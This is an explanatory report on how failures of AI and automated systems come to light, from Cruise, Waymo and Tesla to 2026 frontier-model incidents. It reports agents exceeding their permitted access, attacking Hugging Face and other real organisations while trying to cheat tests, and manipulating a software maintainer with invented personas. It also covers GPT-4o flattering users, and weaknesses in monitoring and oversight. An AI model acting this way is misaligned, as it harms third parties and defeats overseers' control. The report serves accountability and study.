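Since June 2021, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems. Companies at first had one day to report the most serious crashes, which was extended to five days in June 2025. The duty to report begins when the company learns of the crash, even if it learns from a news story or a lawsuit.

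Having companies report crashes to NHTSA removes several obstacles that kept earlier failures hidden. A person hit by a car doesn't need to know that software was driving, find the right agency or persuade a journalist. Companies all use the same form, so NHTSA can spot a pattern in crashes that look like separate accidents to the people involved.

But the crash reports don't include how far each company's cars have driven. Suppose one company reports 40 crashes over 10 million miles and another reports 20 over 2 million. The second has half as many crashes but two and a half times as many per mile. NHTSA also warns that companies differ in how much they learn about crashes. A company whose cars send it detailed sensor data will report crashes that a company with poorer equipment would miss, so better monitoring can make a company look worse.

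### What Cruise left out

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. Then it tried to pull over with the woman trapped underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet.

The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company met officials the next day. Cruise's leaders had meant to play the officials the full video without explaining it, but the internet connection was poor, and nobody told the officials what they might have missed. Cruise's written crash report to NHTSA also omitted the dragging.

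California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which licenses driverless cars in the state, said it saw the video only up to the first stop. It learned about the rest from another government agency and received the full recording on 13 October. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's driverless permits. Cruise said at the time that it had shown the department the whole video.

People inside Cruise knew about the failure within hours. Enforcement took only about three weeks, and most of that delay came from the company's incomplete account. If the department had relied on Cruise's first version, it would have concluded that the car could not avoid a woman thrown in front of it, and would have missed the dangerous decision the software made after the car had stopped.

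The duty to report gave the authorities a second way to act. In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty over its incomplete reports. In November, in an agreement with federal prosecutors, it admitted filing a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. Cruise and Workado had each failed to supply accurate information that the law required, so prosecutors did not have to prove that Cruise's driving software was defective, and the FTC did not have to test Workado's detector.

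A penalty for omitting information deters a company only if somebody can discover the omission. The dragging would probably have become known eventually, because witnesses, firefighters and the injured woman were at the scene. When a failure injures no one and has no witnesses, the company's own data may be the only record.

### The cameras on the school buses

Waymo's school bus problem did not involve a crash. Drivers in the United States must stop when a school bus extends its stop sign and flashes its red lights, because children may be crossing. If a driverless car passes the bus without hitting anyone, the company has no crash to report.

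In September 2025 a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo car driving around a stopped school bus. NHTSA opened an investigation in October and cited a media report as the reason. The school district in Austin, Texas, had a more systematic record than a single video, which could have shown a rare mistake. Its buses carry cameras to catch drivers who ignore the stop sign, and by late November the district had counted 19 violations by Waymo cars since the school year began in August.

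The cameras also let outsiders check the repair. Waymo had updated its software, and the district told the company that at least five of the violations had happened after an update. Waymo had its own recordings of every trip, but without the bus cameras, outsiders would have had to take its word that the change had worked. In December 2025 the company recalled more than 3,000 vehicles for a software update. It said that nobody had been hurt. Austin buses recorded more violations after that, and in January 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but cannot fine companies, opened its own inquiry.

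Austin had installed the bus cameras to fine human drivers, and they produced evidence against Waymo only by chance. Buses in other cities often have no cameras, so an absence of recorded violations there would mean little, and Waymo's cars may have driven no worse in Austin than elsewhere. The reports that newer laws require from developers of frontier models also need a second record to check them against, and outsiders rarely have a separate log of what a model did.

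These are the dates for the cases in which authorities went looking:

| Case | Deployment | First notice | First publication or complaint | Official action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IntelliVision | By late 2018 | By September 2023 | December 2024 | December 2024 (FTC complaint and settlement) |
| DoNotPay | 2019 | By January 2023 | By January 2023 | September 2024 (FTC complaint) |
| Workado | By November 2022 | By September 2023 | April 2025 | April 2025 (proposed order) |
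| Pieces | Unknown | Unknown | September 2024 | September 2024 (settlement) |
| ChatGPT in Italy | November 2022 | March 2023 | March 2023 | March 2023 (block) |
| Replika | 2017 | By February 2023 | By February 2023 | February 2023 (block) |
| Earnest | Unknown | Unknown | July 2025 | July 2025 (settlement) |
| Cruise | 2022 | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 (suspension) |
| Waymo | 2025 (Austin and Atlanta) | By September 2025 | September 2025 | October 2025 (investigation) |

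For IntelliVision and Workado, the date of first notice comes from the FTC's file numbers. The fastest actions were against Cruise, ChatGPT and Replika, where the authority could suspend a service before finishing its investigation. The FTC took more than a year in each of its three cases, partly because it was negotiating permanent orders.

### How priorities change the record

An agency that searches for violations has to choose what to look for, and new leadership can change that choice. Rytr, an AI writing tool, had a feature that generated customer reviews. In the sweep that included DoNotPay, the FTC alleged that the feature added specific details users had not supplied, and that some subscribers had produced tens of thousands of reviews. Ferguson and fellow commissioner Melissa Holyoak dissented because they thought the FTC was punishing a company for what its customers might do with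 a useful tool. The majority made the order against Rytr final in December 2024.

A year later, with Ferguson as chairman, the FTC set the order aside. It said the complaint had not described a violation and the order burdened AI innovation. The White House had told the agency to review its earlier AI orders for such burdens. No new facts about Rytr had emerged. Anyone counting enforcement actions now has to decide whether to include this case.

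The FTC still brings AI cases over false claims about what a product can do, but it now targets tools that other people might misuse less often. Ferguson had voted for the DoNotPay and IntelliVision orders, and the FTC completed the Workado and Cox Media Group cases under his leadership.

In July 2026 the FTC also proposed a policy statement arguing that AI companies may deceive consumers if they distort a system's outputs to pursue undisclosed ideological aims. The announcement criticises Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act, a law against discrimination by automated systems, for appearing to force companies to alter their models' output. Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) contrasts the proposal with earlier FTC work on AI, which mostly concerned claims about capabilities. Hallucinations and technical errors would not automatically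 count as violations, according to Board Stewardship's *FTC Proposes AI Accuracy Policy Under Consumer Protection Law* (2026).

The legal reasoning resembles Ferguson's argument about IntelliVision, since both start from what a reasonable consumer would think a company is promising. But IntelliVision had made a specific claim, and NIST had measurements relevant to it, while the proposed statement relies on a general expectation that AI systems will be accurate. Techdirt's opinion piece *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns* (2026) objects that the statement doesn't identify a single false advertisement or deceived consumer, and argues that the choices it targets are editorial decisions that the US Constitution protects. *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement* (2026) is more sympathetic. Sayyed agrees that people who rely on AI for important decisions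 should know if it pursues aims they wouldn't expect, but thinks other parts of the statement depart from the FTC's established approach.

Money and staff also limit what an authority can pursue. PPC Land reports that Portugal's data protection authority opened 3,201 cases in 2025 and issued two fines. Most of those cases had nothing to do with AI, but a list of fines can leave out most of an authority's work.

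If the FTC adopts its proposal, a company could face a federal deception case for adjusting a hiring model to reduce a racial gap without saying so. Leaving the gap alone would be unlikely to lead to a federal case while disparate impact remains a low priority.

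## Inside the company: missing tests, ignored warnings and whistleblowers

A regulator's demand for documents only works if someone at the company wrote something down. The company may never have run a test that could expose a fault in its AI system, or its test may have missed it. Staff may also have seen the fault and fixed it, or no one may have acted on what they saw.

| What happened inside | Example | How outsiders found out |
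|---|---|---|
| No test | Workado's AI-text detector | The FTC looked for the evidence behind an advertised figure |
| A test that missed the fault | OpenAI's GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Users complained, then OpenAI explained |
| Staff saw a danger and told nobody outside | The Tumbler Ridge attacker's ChatGPT account | A mass shooting, then a leak |
| Staff saw the fault and dealt with it | Amazon's recruiting model | Five people talked to a reporter |

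A missing test is fairly easy to prove once somebody asks for the results, because the company has none to hand over. The other three outcomes are harder to see from outside, and a fault that staff fix before release normally leaves no public record.

### The update that passed its tests

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o. It finished the next day and soon had to withdraw the update. That month, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week after the rollout, says the new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

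OpenAI had put the update through its usual checks. Automated tests measured skills such as mathematics, coding and conversation, and safety tests mostly covered harm that a malicious user could cause. Experienced staff chatted with the model, a step the company informally calls a "vibe check". A small number of users also tried the new version in an A/B test, which compared their reactions with those of people using the old version. The automated results generally looked good, and the users seemed to like the update.

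Some of OpenAI's staff testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style and did not name flattery as the problem. OpenAI's researchers had been discussing the risk of flattery for a while, but the release process included no test for it. The company released the model because its metrics were good, despite the unease of a few testers.

The user trial was unlikely to catch this fault because it measured whether people liked the replies, and people often like flattery. OpenAI had also started training the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it thinks probably made the problem worse. Users' preference for agreeable answers therefore made the model more flattering and then led them to rate it well in the trial. A larger trial would not have fixed this, because it would only have measured the same preference more precisely.

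Users noticed the change soon after the update was released. VentureBeat (2025) describes widespread reports that ChatGPT had become overly agreeable and even supported delusions. Unlike most people in these cases, regular users could compare the chatbot with the version they had used the week before. If the same change had happened gradually over a year, I suspect far fewer would have complained.

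OpenAI could see by Sunday 27 April that something was wrong, so the detection lag was at most three days. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. It is unclear whether users or OpenAI's own monitoring detected the problem first. The testers had the earliest hint but did not recognise the fault, so they don't count as first detectors.

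Restoring an old version undoes only the changes made after it. Adam Raine died on 11 April, before the update, so OpenAI probably restored the version he had been using.

OpenAI promised to add tests for flattery and to block launches over problems such as deception or unreliability, even when the only evidence is testers' judgement. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early, and to announce small updates along with their known limitations. Outsiders can check the announcements, but not whether testers' concerns now stop launches, because they can't see which launches were blocked.

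### A banned account and no call to the police

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, and then herself. Six of the victims were at the local secondary school. Later that month, The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026) reported that OpenAI staff had discussed her eight months before the attack.

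In June 2025 she had described scenarios involving gun violence to ChatGPT over several days. Software flagged the conversations and people reviewed them, whereas no employee is known to have read the flagged messages in the Raine case. About a dozen employees debated what to do, and some urged the company's leaders to alert Canadian police, but the leaders decided against it. OpenAI closed her account but concluded that her activity did not meet its threshold for a report, which was a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm.

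She opened a second account, which OpenAI's system for spotting returning banned users failed to detect. The company found it only after her name became public. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, disclosed this in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon. She also wrote that OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible, and that under the new criteria it would report the account it banned in June.

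That admission doesn't prove that the original decision was careless, since most people who write about violence never attack anyone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in 2,000 accounts banned for violent content belongs to a future attacker. Reporting all of them would give the police 1,999 other names for every attacker. But the police have information that the company lacks. Suppose officers had already removed guns from the homes of half of the future attackers and 1 percent of the others. If the police used their files to select only those people, one in about 41 would be a future attacker, but they would miss the other half of the attackers.

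The police did have such a file in this case. According to *The Wall Street Journal*, officers had visited the attacker's home several times over mental health concerns and had temporarily removed guns. Nobody connected that history with the conversations OpenAI had. A report to the police might still not have prevented the attack, because they had already judged the risk once and the guns had been returned.

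In the invented example, officers could probably investigate 41 people to find one attacker. But the other 40 would get a visit over something they had typed in private, and OpenAI says it weighs the distress such visits cause against the risk of violence.

The parents of a critically wounded girl filed the first lawsuit on 9 March 2026, The Associated Press (2026) reported. Seven families sued in California in April, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town that month for not alerting the police. Thirty more complaints followed on 2 September. According to *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026), these complaints allege that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat and recommended telling the police, but that the department responsible for public relations overruled them. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said it was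 "absolutely false" that the head of that department had been involved.

One of the complaints makes this allegation "on information and belief", a legal phrase for something that plaintiffs believe but can't yet prove first-hand. There is good evidence that some staff wanted to call the police, but who turned them down and why is still disputed.

OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the cases, arguing that the First Amendment protects conversations with AI as it protects books and video games (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*). It also wanted the chat logs kept secret. The British Columbia government, which is also suing OpenAI, opposed the secrecy (The Canadian Press, 2026, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*). On 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered that the logs be released on 8 December,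 except for the parts about weapons and explosives. The logs will let the public judge how alarming the conversations were. The plaintiffs need OpenAI's internal messages to learn who made the decision, and a dismissal could end their chance of getting them.

Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many similar accounts it banned without telling the police. In March, the Canadian minister asked the company to reassess every message it had flagged in the past year, according to Osman's *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (2026). He later said OpenAI would do so. BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting* reports that the company's spokesperson did not specifically confirm this.

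### The crash data on Tesla's servers

Tesla had the evidence in *Benavides v. Tesla* for years, although it says it did not know that. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. He bent down to look for his phone, and the car crossed a junction at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

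Within moments of the crash, the car's computer sent Tesla a "snapshot" of its sensor data and marked its own copy for deletion. When the plaintiffs' lawyers asked for the crash data in 2023, Tesla searched its servers by identification number, found no snapshot and concluded that the car had never sent one. In 2024 the lawyers obtained the car's computers from the Florida Highway Patrol. Thadani and Siddiqui's *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* reports that a hacker known as greentheonly found the data within minutes, along with confirmation that Tesla had received it.

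The plaintiffs accused Tesla of hiding the data. A Tesla engineer testified that somebody at the company had probably deleted the copy in its central database. Tesla's lawyer called the company's handling "clumsy" but denied any impropriety. Judge Beth Bloom of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida found too little evidence that Tesla had deliberately withheld or tried to destroy the data (*Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions*, 2025). She ruled that the company had been negligent and ordered it to pay the plaintiffs' costs of recovering and analysing the data.

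The recovered data showed that the car detected a vehicle about 170 feet ahead and a pedestrian about 116 feet ahead. At 62 mph, or 91 feet per second, it would have reached them in roughly 1.9 and 1.3 seconds. Tesla told the jury that the video showed McGee could have reacted if he had been watching the road. The plaintiffs argued that the car had failed to warn him that the road was ending.

In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 percent responsible. Its share of the $129 million in compensation was $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages, for a total of $243 million. Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla has appealed. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to justify punishment, and that the jury put most of the blame on the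 driver.

The upload alone doesn't make Tesla the first detector, because uploaded data, like an error log, can go unread. The engineer's testimony about a deletion leaves open whether somebody did look at the data. The plaintiffs could challenge Tesla's account only because a second copy survived in police storage. Greentheonly says Tesla has since tightened access to crash data, and that he could not extract it from a similar crash today.

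### The recruiting model that Amazon dropped

Amazon's engineers found that their own hiring software was biased against women. They began building it in 2014 to rate job applicants from one to five stars. By 2015 they had realised that it did not rate candidates for technical jobs in a gender-neutral way. It marked down CVs that contained the word "women's", for instance in the name of a club or college.

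The engineers made the software treat such terms as neutral, but a model trained on past hiring can pick up other signs of an applicant's sex, such as a preference for certain verbs. Amazon abandoned the tool by early 2017 because it couldn't be sure that the model would not discriminate in new ways, according to Privacy International's *After three years, Amazon stopped using an AI-based hiring tool*. Another reason was that the software was returning results almost at random, according to Arab News' *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (2018), a reprint of the original Reuters story. We therefore can't tell from this case whether Amazon would have given up a biased tool that worked well.

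*Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018) revealed the project to the public in October 2018. Dastin, who later broke the Rite Aid story, had spoken to five people familiar with the project. Without them, one of the best-known examples of AI bias would have stayed secret. The publicity was also partly unfair to Amazon, because a company that never checked its hiring software would have had no findings to leak.

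| Case | Deployment | First notice | First publication or complaint | Official action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | April 2025 | By 27 April 2025 | April 2025 | None known |
| Tumbler Ridge account | November 2022 (ChatGPT) | June 2025 | February 2026 | Lawsuits pending |
| *Benavides v. Tesla* | By April 2019 | By April 2021 | April 2021 (lawsuit) | August 2025 (verdict, under appeal) |
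| Amazon's recruiting model | Unclear (built from 2014) | By 2015 | October 2018 | None known |

### When employees speak out

Amazon's insiders spoke out roughly three years after the company found the bias. The debate inside OpenAI over the Tumbler Ridge account became public only after eight people had been killed. Rite Aid's guards told Reuters about problems dating as far back as 2013. In all three cases the sources went to a reporter, mostly anonymously, when it was too late to prevent the harm or the company had already dealt with the problem. Other employees may have gone to an agency in time without the public knowing, since agencies rarely name the people who complain to them.

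Money and contracts give employees good reasons to wait before speaking out. In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements never to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. At a fast-growing start-up, that equity can be worth more than everything else an employee owns. OpenAI dropped the terms, and Altman said the company had never taken back anyone's earned equity, but the threat alone can keep people quiet.

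People who leave a company can warn the public in general terms. Safety researchers did so when they quit OpenAI and Anthropic in February 2026, according to *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026). A general warning carries less legal risk than a leaked document, but it gives investigators much less evidence.

In October 2026, three fired OpenAI employees said the company had punished them for speaking out about safety. OpenAI said it had dismissed them for mishandling sensitive information (Huo, 2026, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*). Disputes like this are hard to judge from outside. Employees usually need documents to convince others of a warning, and sharing those documents may break the company's rules even if the warning is right.

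Employees who notice a problem also need somewhere to report it. A guard who sees a false accusation can describe it to a consumer agency, but an OpenAI tester who felt in April 2025 that a model was slightly off had no violation to report and no agency responsible for hearing the concern. In a June 2024 open letter, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind argued that ordinary whistleblower protections cover illegal acts, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. Some newer laws protect staff who report certain serious AI risks, but it is not clear that they would cover reports about an overly flattering chatbot.

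The employees who wanted to report the Tumbler Ridge account had an authority in mind, but the decision belonged to the company. CIPPIC, a Canadian technology law clinic, says there is no rule on what AI companies must do when their systems detect alarming behaviour. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that the only people examining these safety systems are those who profit from them.

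### The defence that testing works

Companies can reply that these cases are exceptions. Perhaps their tests catch most failures and they fix them before release, so no case arises. The incident counts don't rule this out, because insiders could be catching half of all failures and still account for only 5 percent of the public record. Amazon's recruiting model supports this defence. The GPT-4o update counts against it, but it is only one missed failure, and we don't know how many others internal tests have caught.

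A company could estimate how many faults its testers miss by planting some on purpose. Suppose one team secretly puts 50 faults into trial versions of a model and the usual testers find 40 of them, or 80 percent. If the same testers find 120 real faults, and real faults are as easy to find as planted ones, there are about 120 / 0.8 = 150 real faults, and the testers missed about 30. With only 50 planted faults, the detection rate could plausibly be from 67 to 89 percent, so the testers could have missed from about 15 to 60 real faults.

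The estimate of escaped faults rests on a weak assumption, that planted and real faults are equally easy to find. People plant the kinds of fault they have already thought of, and testers look for the same kinds. OpenAI knew flattery was a risk but had no release test for it, so a team planting faults might well have left it out too. The estimate would then be too low.

Companies could also keep a dated list of every serious fault, recording who found it and whether that was before or after release. An outside auditor could compare the list with user complaints to check that the company had not left out embarrassing faults. The review that Canada's minister requested would do something similar for decisions about which conversations to report. If OpenAI applied its new criteria to a year of flagged conversations and published how many it would now report, outsiders would learn how often staff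 had seen a danger that the company did not report.

Little of this evidence is public. OpenAI describes its safety tests for major launches in documents called system cards, and Anthropic and Google publish similar ones. These documents show what a company looked for and often what it found, but no AI company is known to publish a full count of the faults it caught before release and the faults it missed. Companies may disclose even less about smaller updates. OpenAI did not proactively announce the April 2025 update because it expected the changes to be subtle, and it later admitted that its release notes had contained too little information.

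OpenAI's account of that update is closer to what outsiders need. It lists the tests the model passed, the testers' doubts and the day the company realised its mistake. But OpenAI published it after users had exposed the fault. Similar accounts of faults that no outsider had noticed would be much better evidence that internal testing works.

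## Frontier-model incidents of 2026 and who noticed them

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its AI models had attacked real organisations during tests of the models' hacking skills. At least two of those organisations had not noticed the attacks until Anthropic told them. OpenAI and a British government institute disclosed similar incidents the same summer. All the incidents involved frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of the time) working as agents, which carry out long tasks on their own using software tools.

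Most of the ways people caught failures in the earlier cases could not have worked here. The testers had switched off some of the safeguards in the public versions of these models, so customers never saw the behaviour and reporters could not reproduce it by opening an account. The victims could see only their own side of an attack, and nearly all the evidence of what the models had done was in the testers' logs.

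### Hugging Face caught an intruder it could not name

Hugging Face, which runs a website where people share AI models and datasets, announced on 16 July that it had detected an intrusion into its servers earlier that week and that an AI agent system had carried out the whole attack. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company detected the break-in through a process that uses a language model to sort security alerts. Staff then had AI agents analyse a log of more than 17,000 events, which took hours instead of the usual days. They first tried commercial AI models, but the models' safeguards could not tell an investigator from an attacker and blocked the work, so staff used a freely available model on the company's own machines. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing whose agents were responsible.

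Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents were its own. They had attacked Hugging Face while looking for ways to cheat on an internal test. OpenAI's post describes the attack and then says, "OpenAI's security team discovered this anomalous activity internally." A reader would naturally conclude that OpenAI itself had noticed the attack on Hugging Face.

Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) bases its chronology on a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference in August, and the company's technical report of 26 August largely agrees with it. According to OpenAI, it first contacted Hugging Face on 17 July (Willison says 16 July), as a worried customer asking whether the intruder at Hugging Face had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July an alert led OpenAI's security staff to unusual activity on the company's own systems, which at first they had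 no reason to connect with Hugging Face. The next day they found Hugging Face login credentials among files the agents had saved, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while dealing with the intruder.

OpenAI's statement is therefore true of the activity on its own systems but misleading about the break-in. Hugging Face's investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server but are not known to have recognised what it meant. OpenAI had the stolen credentials and would presumably have called Hugging Face about them, so it might have uncovered the break-in about a week late even if Hugging Face had missed it. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* called it unclear whether OpenAI would have identified the attack without Hugging Face's analysis, and nothing published since has settled the question.

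Hugging Face was in much the same position as Tristan Jackson-Stankunas, who knew that Rite Aid had accused the wrong man but not that software might have caused the mistake. Unlike him, Hugging Face had security staff and its own logs, and it made an announcement that the responsible company was likely to read.

### The warnings OpenAI already had

The alert of 19 July was not OpenAI's first. Its technical report describes three earlier occasions on which staff saw part of the problem:

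| Date | What OpenAI's staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents leaving messages for one another and using the internet without permission | No response known |
| 27 June | A security alert, which they traced to agents in a hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test could continue |
| 5 July | Unauthorised accounts and changes on an internal server | Took the server offline, made repairs and resumed testing on 7 July |
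| 19 July | Another alert about internal systems | Investigated and stopped the tests |

The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, after the first three of these warnings. The attack grew out of test runs that OpenAI began launching on 7 July, so a longer pause would probably have prevented it. OpenAI says that the leaders who handle incidents did not understand the significance of the agents' messages in early July, although another team had seen some of them in May. The people who noticed the problem at Rite Aid also lacked the power to stop it.

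OpenAI's staff were the first to detect the agents' misuse of the company's own systems, by 27 June at the latest. The team in May may have recognised the problem earlier, but OpenAI doesn't say how that team interpreted the messages. Hugging Face was the first to detect the break-in. The Decoder initially estimated that at least a week passed between the first problematic behaviour and OpenAI's realisation that its models were the intruders. The gap is more than ten weeks if counted from the first attempt described in the technical report, on 8 May.

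OpenAI now has software that reads its models' written reasoning during tests, and says it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That may be right, but it is easier to design an alarm for an incident after studying it. Staff also received an alert two weeks before the break-in and let the test run. A second change addresses this more directly, because OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

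This chronology comes almost entirely from OpenAI, but the company invited in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on six days of work by three researchers at OpenAI's offices. They studied what the agents did and how they reasoned. OpenAI's own investigation was outside their scope, so they did not check who at the company had noticed what.

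### Anthropic searches 141,006 test runs

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to look for similar incidents of its own. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says the company began on 23 July, two days after the announcement, by reviewing 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. It found suspicious transcripts that day and stopped its hacking tests. By the next day it had identified three incidents, the earliest from April.

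In each incident, a Claude model gained access to a real organisation's systems. In the most serious, it reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the outside company that built the tests, had realised that the models could reach the internet. Anthropic notified the three organisations on 27 July. The two it managed to reach had not noticed anything.

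As part of one attack, a Claude model uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. The library's security system removed it about an hour later, after 15 systems had installed it. The removal was automatic, so it doesn't show that any person understood what had happened, and nobody is known to have traced the package to Anthropic.

Anthropic had evidence of the earliest incident for about three months without looking at it. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, admits that its monitoring had largely missed tests of this kind, especially those run with outside companies. Anthropic watched some high-risk tests live, but it generally had software review only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Sampling works well for estimating how often a common error occurs, such as Rite Aid's false matches, but it can easily miss rare ones. The three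 incidents involved six runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500. A random sample of 1 percent would have had about a 6 percent chance of including at least one of the six (1 − 0.99⁶), and a sample of 10 percent would have missed all six more than half the time.

The full search also missed a set of transcripts involving internet access. Anthropic found them in August while preparing transcripts for METR to review. They contained a fourth incident, from January, which had gone unnoticed for about seven months. METR's involvement helped before its researchers had read anything, because Anthropic had to assemble a complete set of records for them.

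Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds. It first scanned them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that were flagged. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This is reassuring, but four incidents are a small test, since a search that caught only 60 percent of such incidents would still have a 13 percent chance of finding all four (0.6⁴). Anthropic also knew what the four looked like before it began the search.

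Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it wrote that the incidents were closer to operational failures than to misconduct by the models, because Claude had repeatedly stated in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. After further experiments, the company concluded that Claude had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue. It conceded that it should not have relied on Claude's statements to make such strong claims about what Claude believed.

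### Three days at the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests frontier models. On the morning of 28 July, its security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff stopped the tests within an hour. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, agents had been acting against real people and organisations since 25 July. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the volunteer who had to approve it.

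The volunteer refused. AISI says the agent edited its earlier posts after someone challenged it in public, so it must still have been running at the time. Outsiders therefore probably recognised the malicious code before AISI did, though they are not known to have realised that it came from a government test. AISI admits that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

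AISI found the activity within three days, whereas Anthropic took about three months to find the earliest of its first three incidents and about seven months to find the fourth. AISI was partly lucky. It had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran, but its general security system happened to pick up the unusual traffic. An agent doing the same things over an ordinary connection might have continued for longer.

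AISI counted 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, about 8 percent, whereas Anthropic found unauthorised access in about one run in 23,500. Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, accounted for 17 of AISI's 19 actions and one of Anthropic's incidents. The two rates measure different things. AISI set a single hard challenge with internet access deliberately switched on, and included failed attempts in its count. Anthropic searched a much wider collection of tests and counted only cases where a model got into somebody else's system.

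### Questions from Congress and the FTC

On 10 August, Casar (2026) and 21 other members of the US Congress wrote to Anthropic. They asked when it had learned of each incident, whether anyone had warned it beforehand, and why Irregular had not detected the incidents. They also asked it to publish the logs. Anthropic had claimed that the models believed they were in a simulation, and the members asked whether it had tested this claim other than by reading the models' written reasoning. They pointed out that Anthropic's own research had found that models often leave out of that reasoning what drives their behaviour.

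Anthropic largely conceded the point in its later assessment. The letter may not have caused the change, because Anthropic was already investigating. But the letter shows that outsiders can find a weakness in a company's explanation without seeing the logs, if the company publishes enough of its reasoning.

Anthropic replied on 24 August but did not release the logs. In a second letter on 2 September, Casar called the reply insufficient and wrote that nothing in it suggested Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught the incidents. He also asked whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular had seen unusual network traffic before 23 July. If anyone had, Anthropic's detection lag would be shorter than it appears, but its failure to act would be harder to excuse.

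The FTC can compel companies to answer its questions, which a letter from individual members of Congress cannot do. On 30 September the agency confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies (Walker, 2026, *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*). On 14 October it sent both companies civil investigative demands, which are compulsory requests for documents and testimony. The only detail that CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* quotes from the agency is its interest in potential consumer protection violations. An unnamed source told Curi (2026, *Scoop*) that each demand runs to more than 50 pages and covers security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials, and that the FTC plans to make executives testify. OpenAI said it would "engage constructively" (Stanciuc, 2026, *FTC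 subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*).

Walker reports that the investigation began before OpenAI's announcement of 21 July. If so, something other than the incidents triggered it, and it is not known what.

The request for marketing materials makes sense because the incidents are hard to fit into consumer protection law. Hugging Face was a victim of OpenAI's test, but the FTC's standards for deception and unfairness concern consumers. The FTC could more easily pursue a company that advertised its models as safe while its logs showed otherwise, because it could compare the claim with the evidence, as it did with Workado's accuracy figure.

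These models were under test, so the first column of dates shows when the failure began instead of a deployment date:

| Case | Start of the failure | First notice | First publication or complaint | Official action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | May 2026 | By 27 June 2026 (misuse of OpenAI's systems); by 16 July 2026 (break-in) | 16 July 2026 | October 2026 (FTC demand) |
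| Anthropic's first three incidents | From April 2026 | July 2026 | 30 July 2026 | October 2026 (FTC demand) |
| Anthropic's fourth incident | January 2026 | August 2026 | After August 2026 | October 2026 (FTC demand) |
| AISI's test | 25 July 2026 | By 28 July 2026 | 4 August 2026 | None known |

The FTC's demands do not accuse either company of breaking the law. A public interest law group had already sued OpenAI on 29 September over the Hugging Face break-in. The eight states that sued OpenAI on 14 October also used the company's admissions about the incident.

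### When a model can tell that it is being tested

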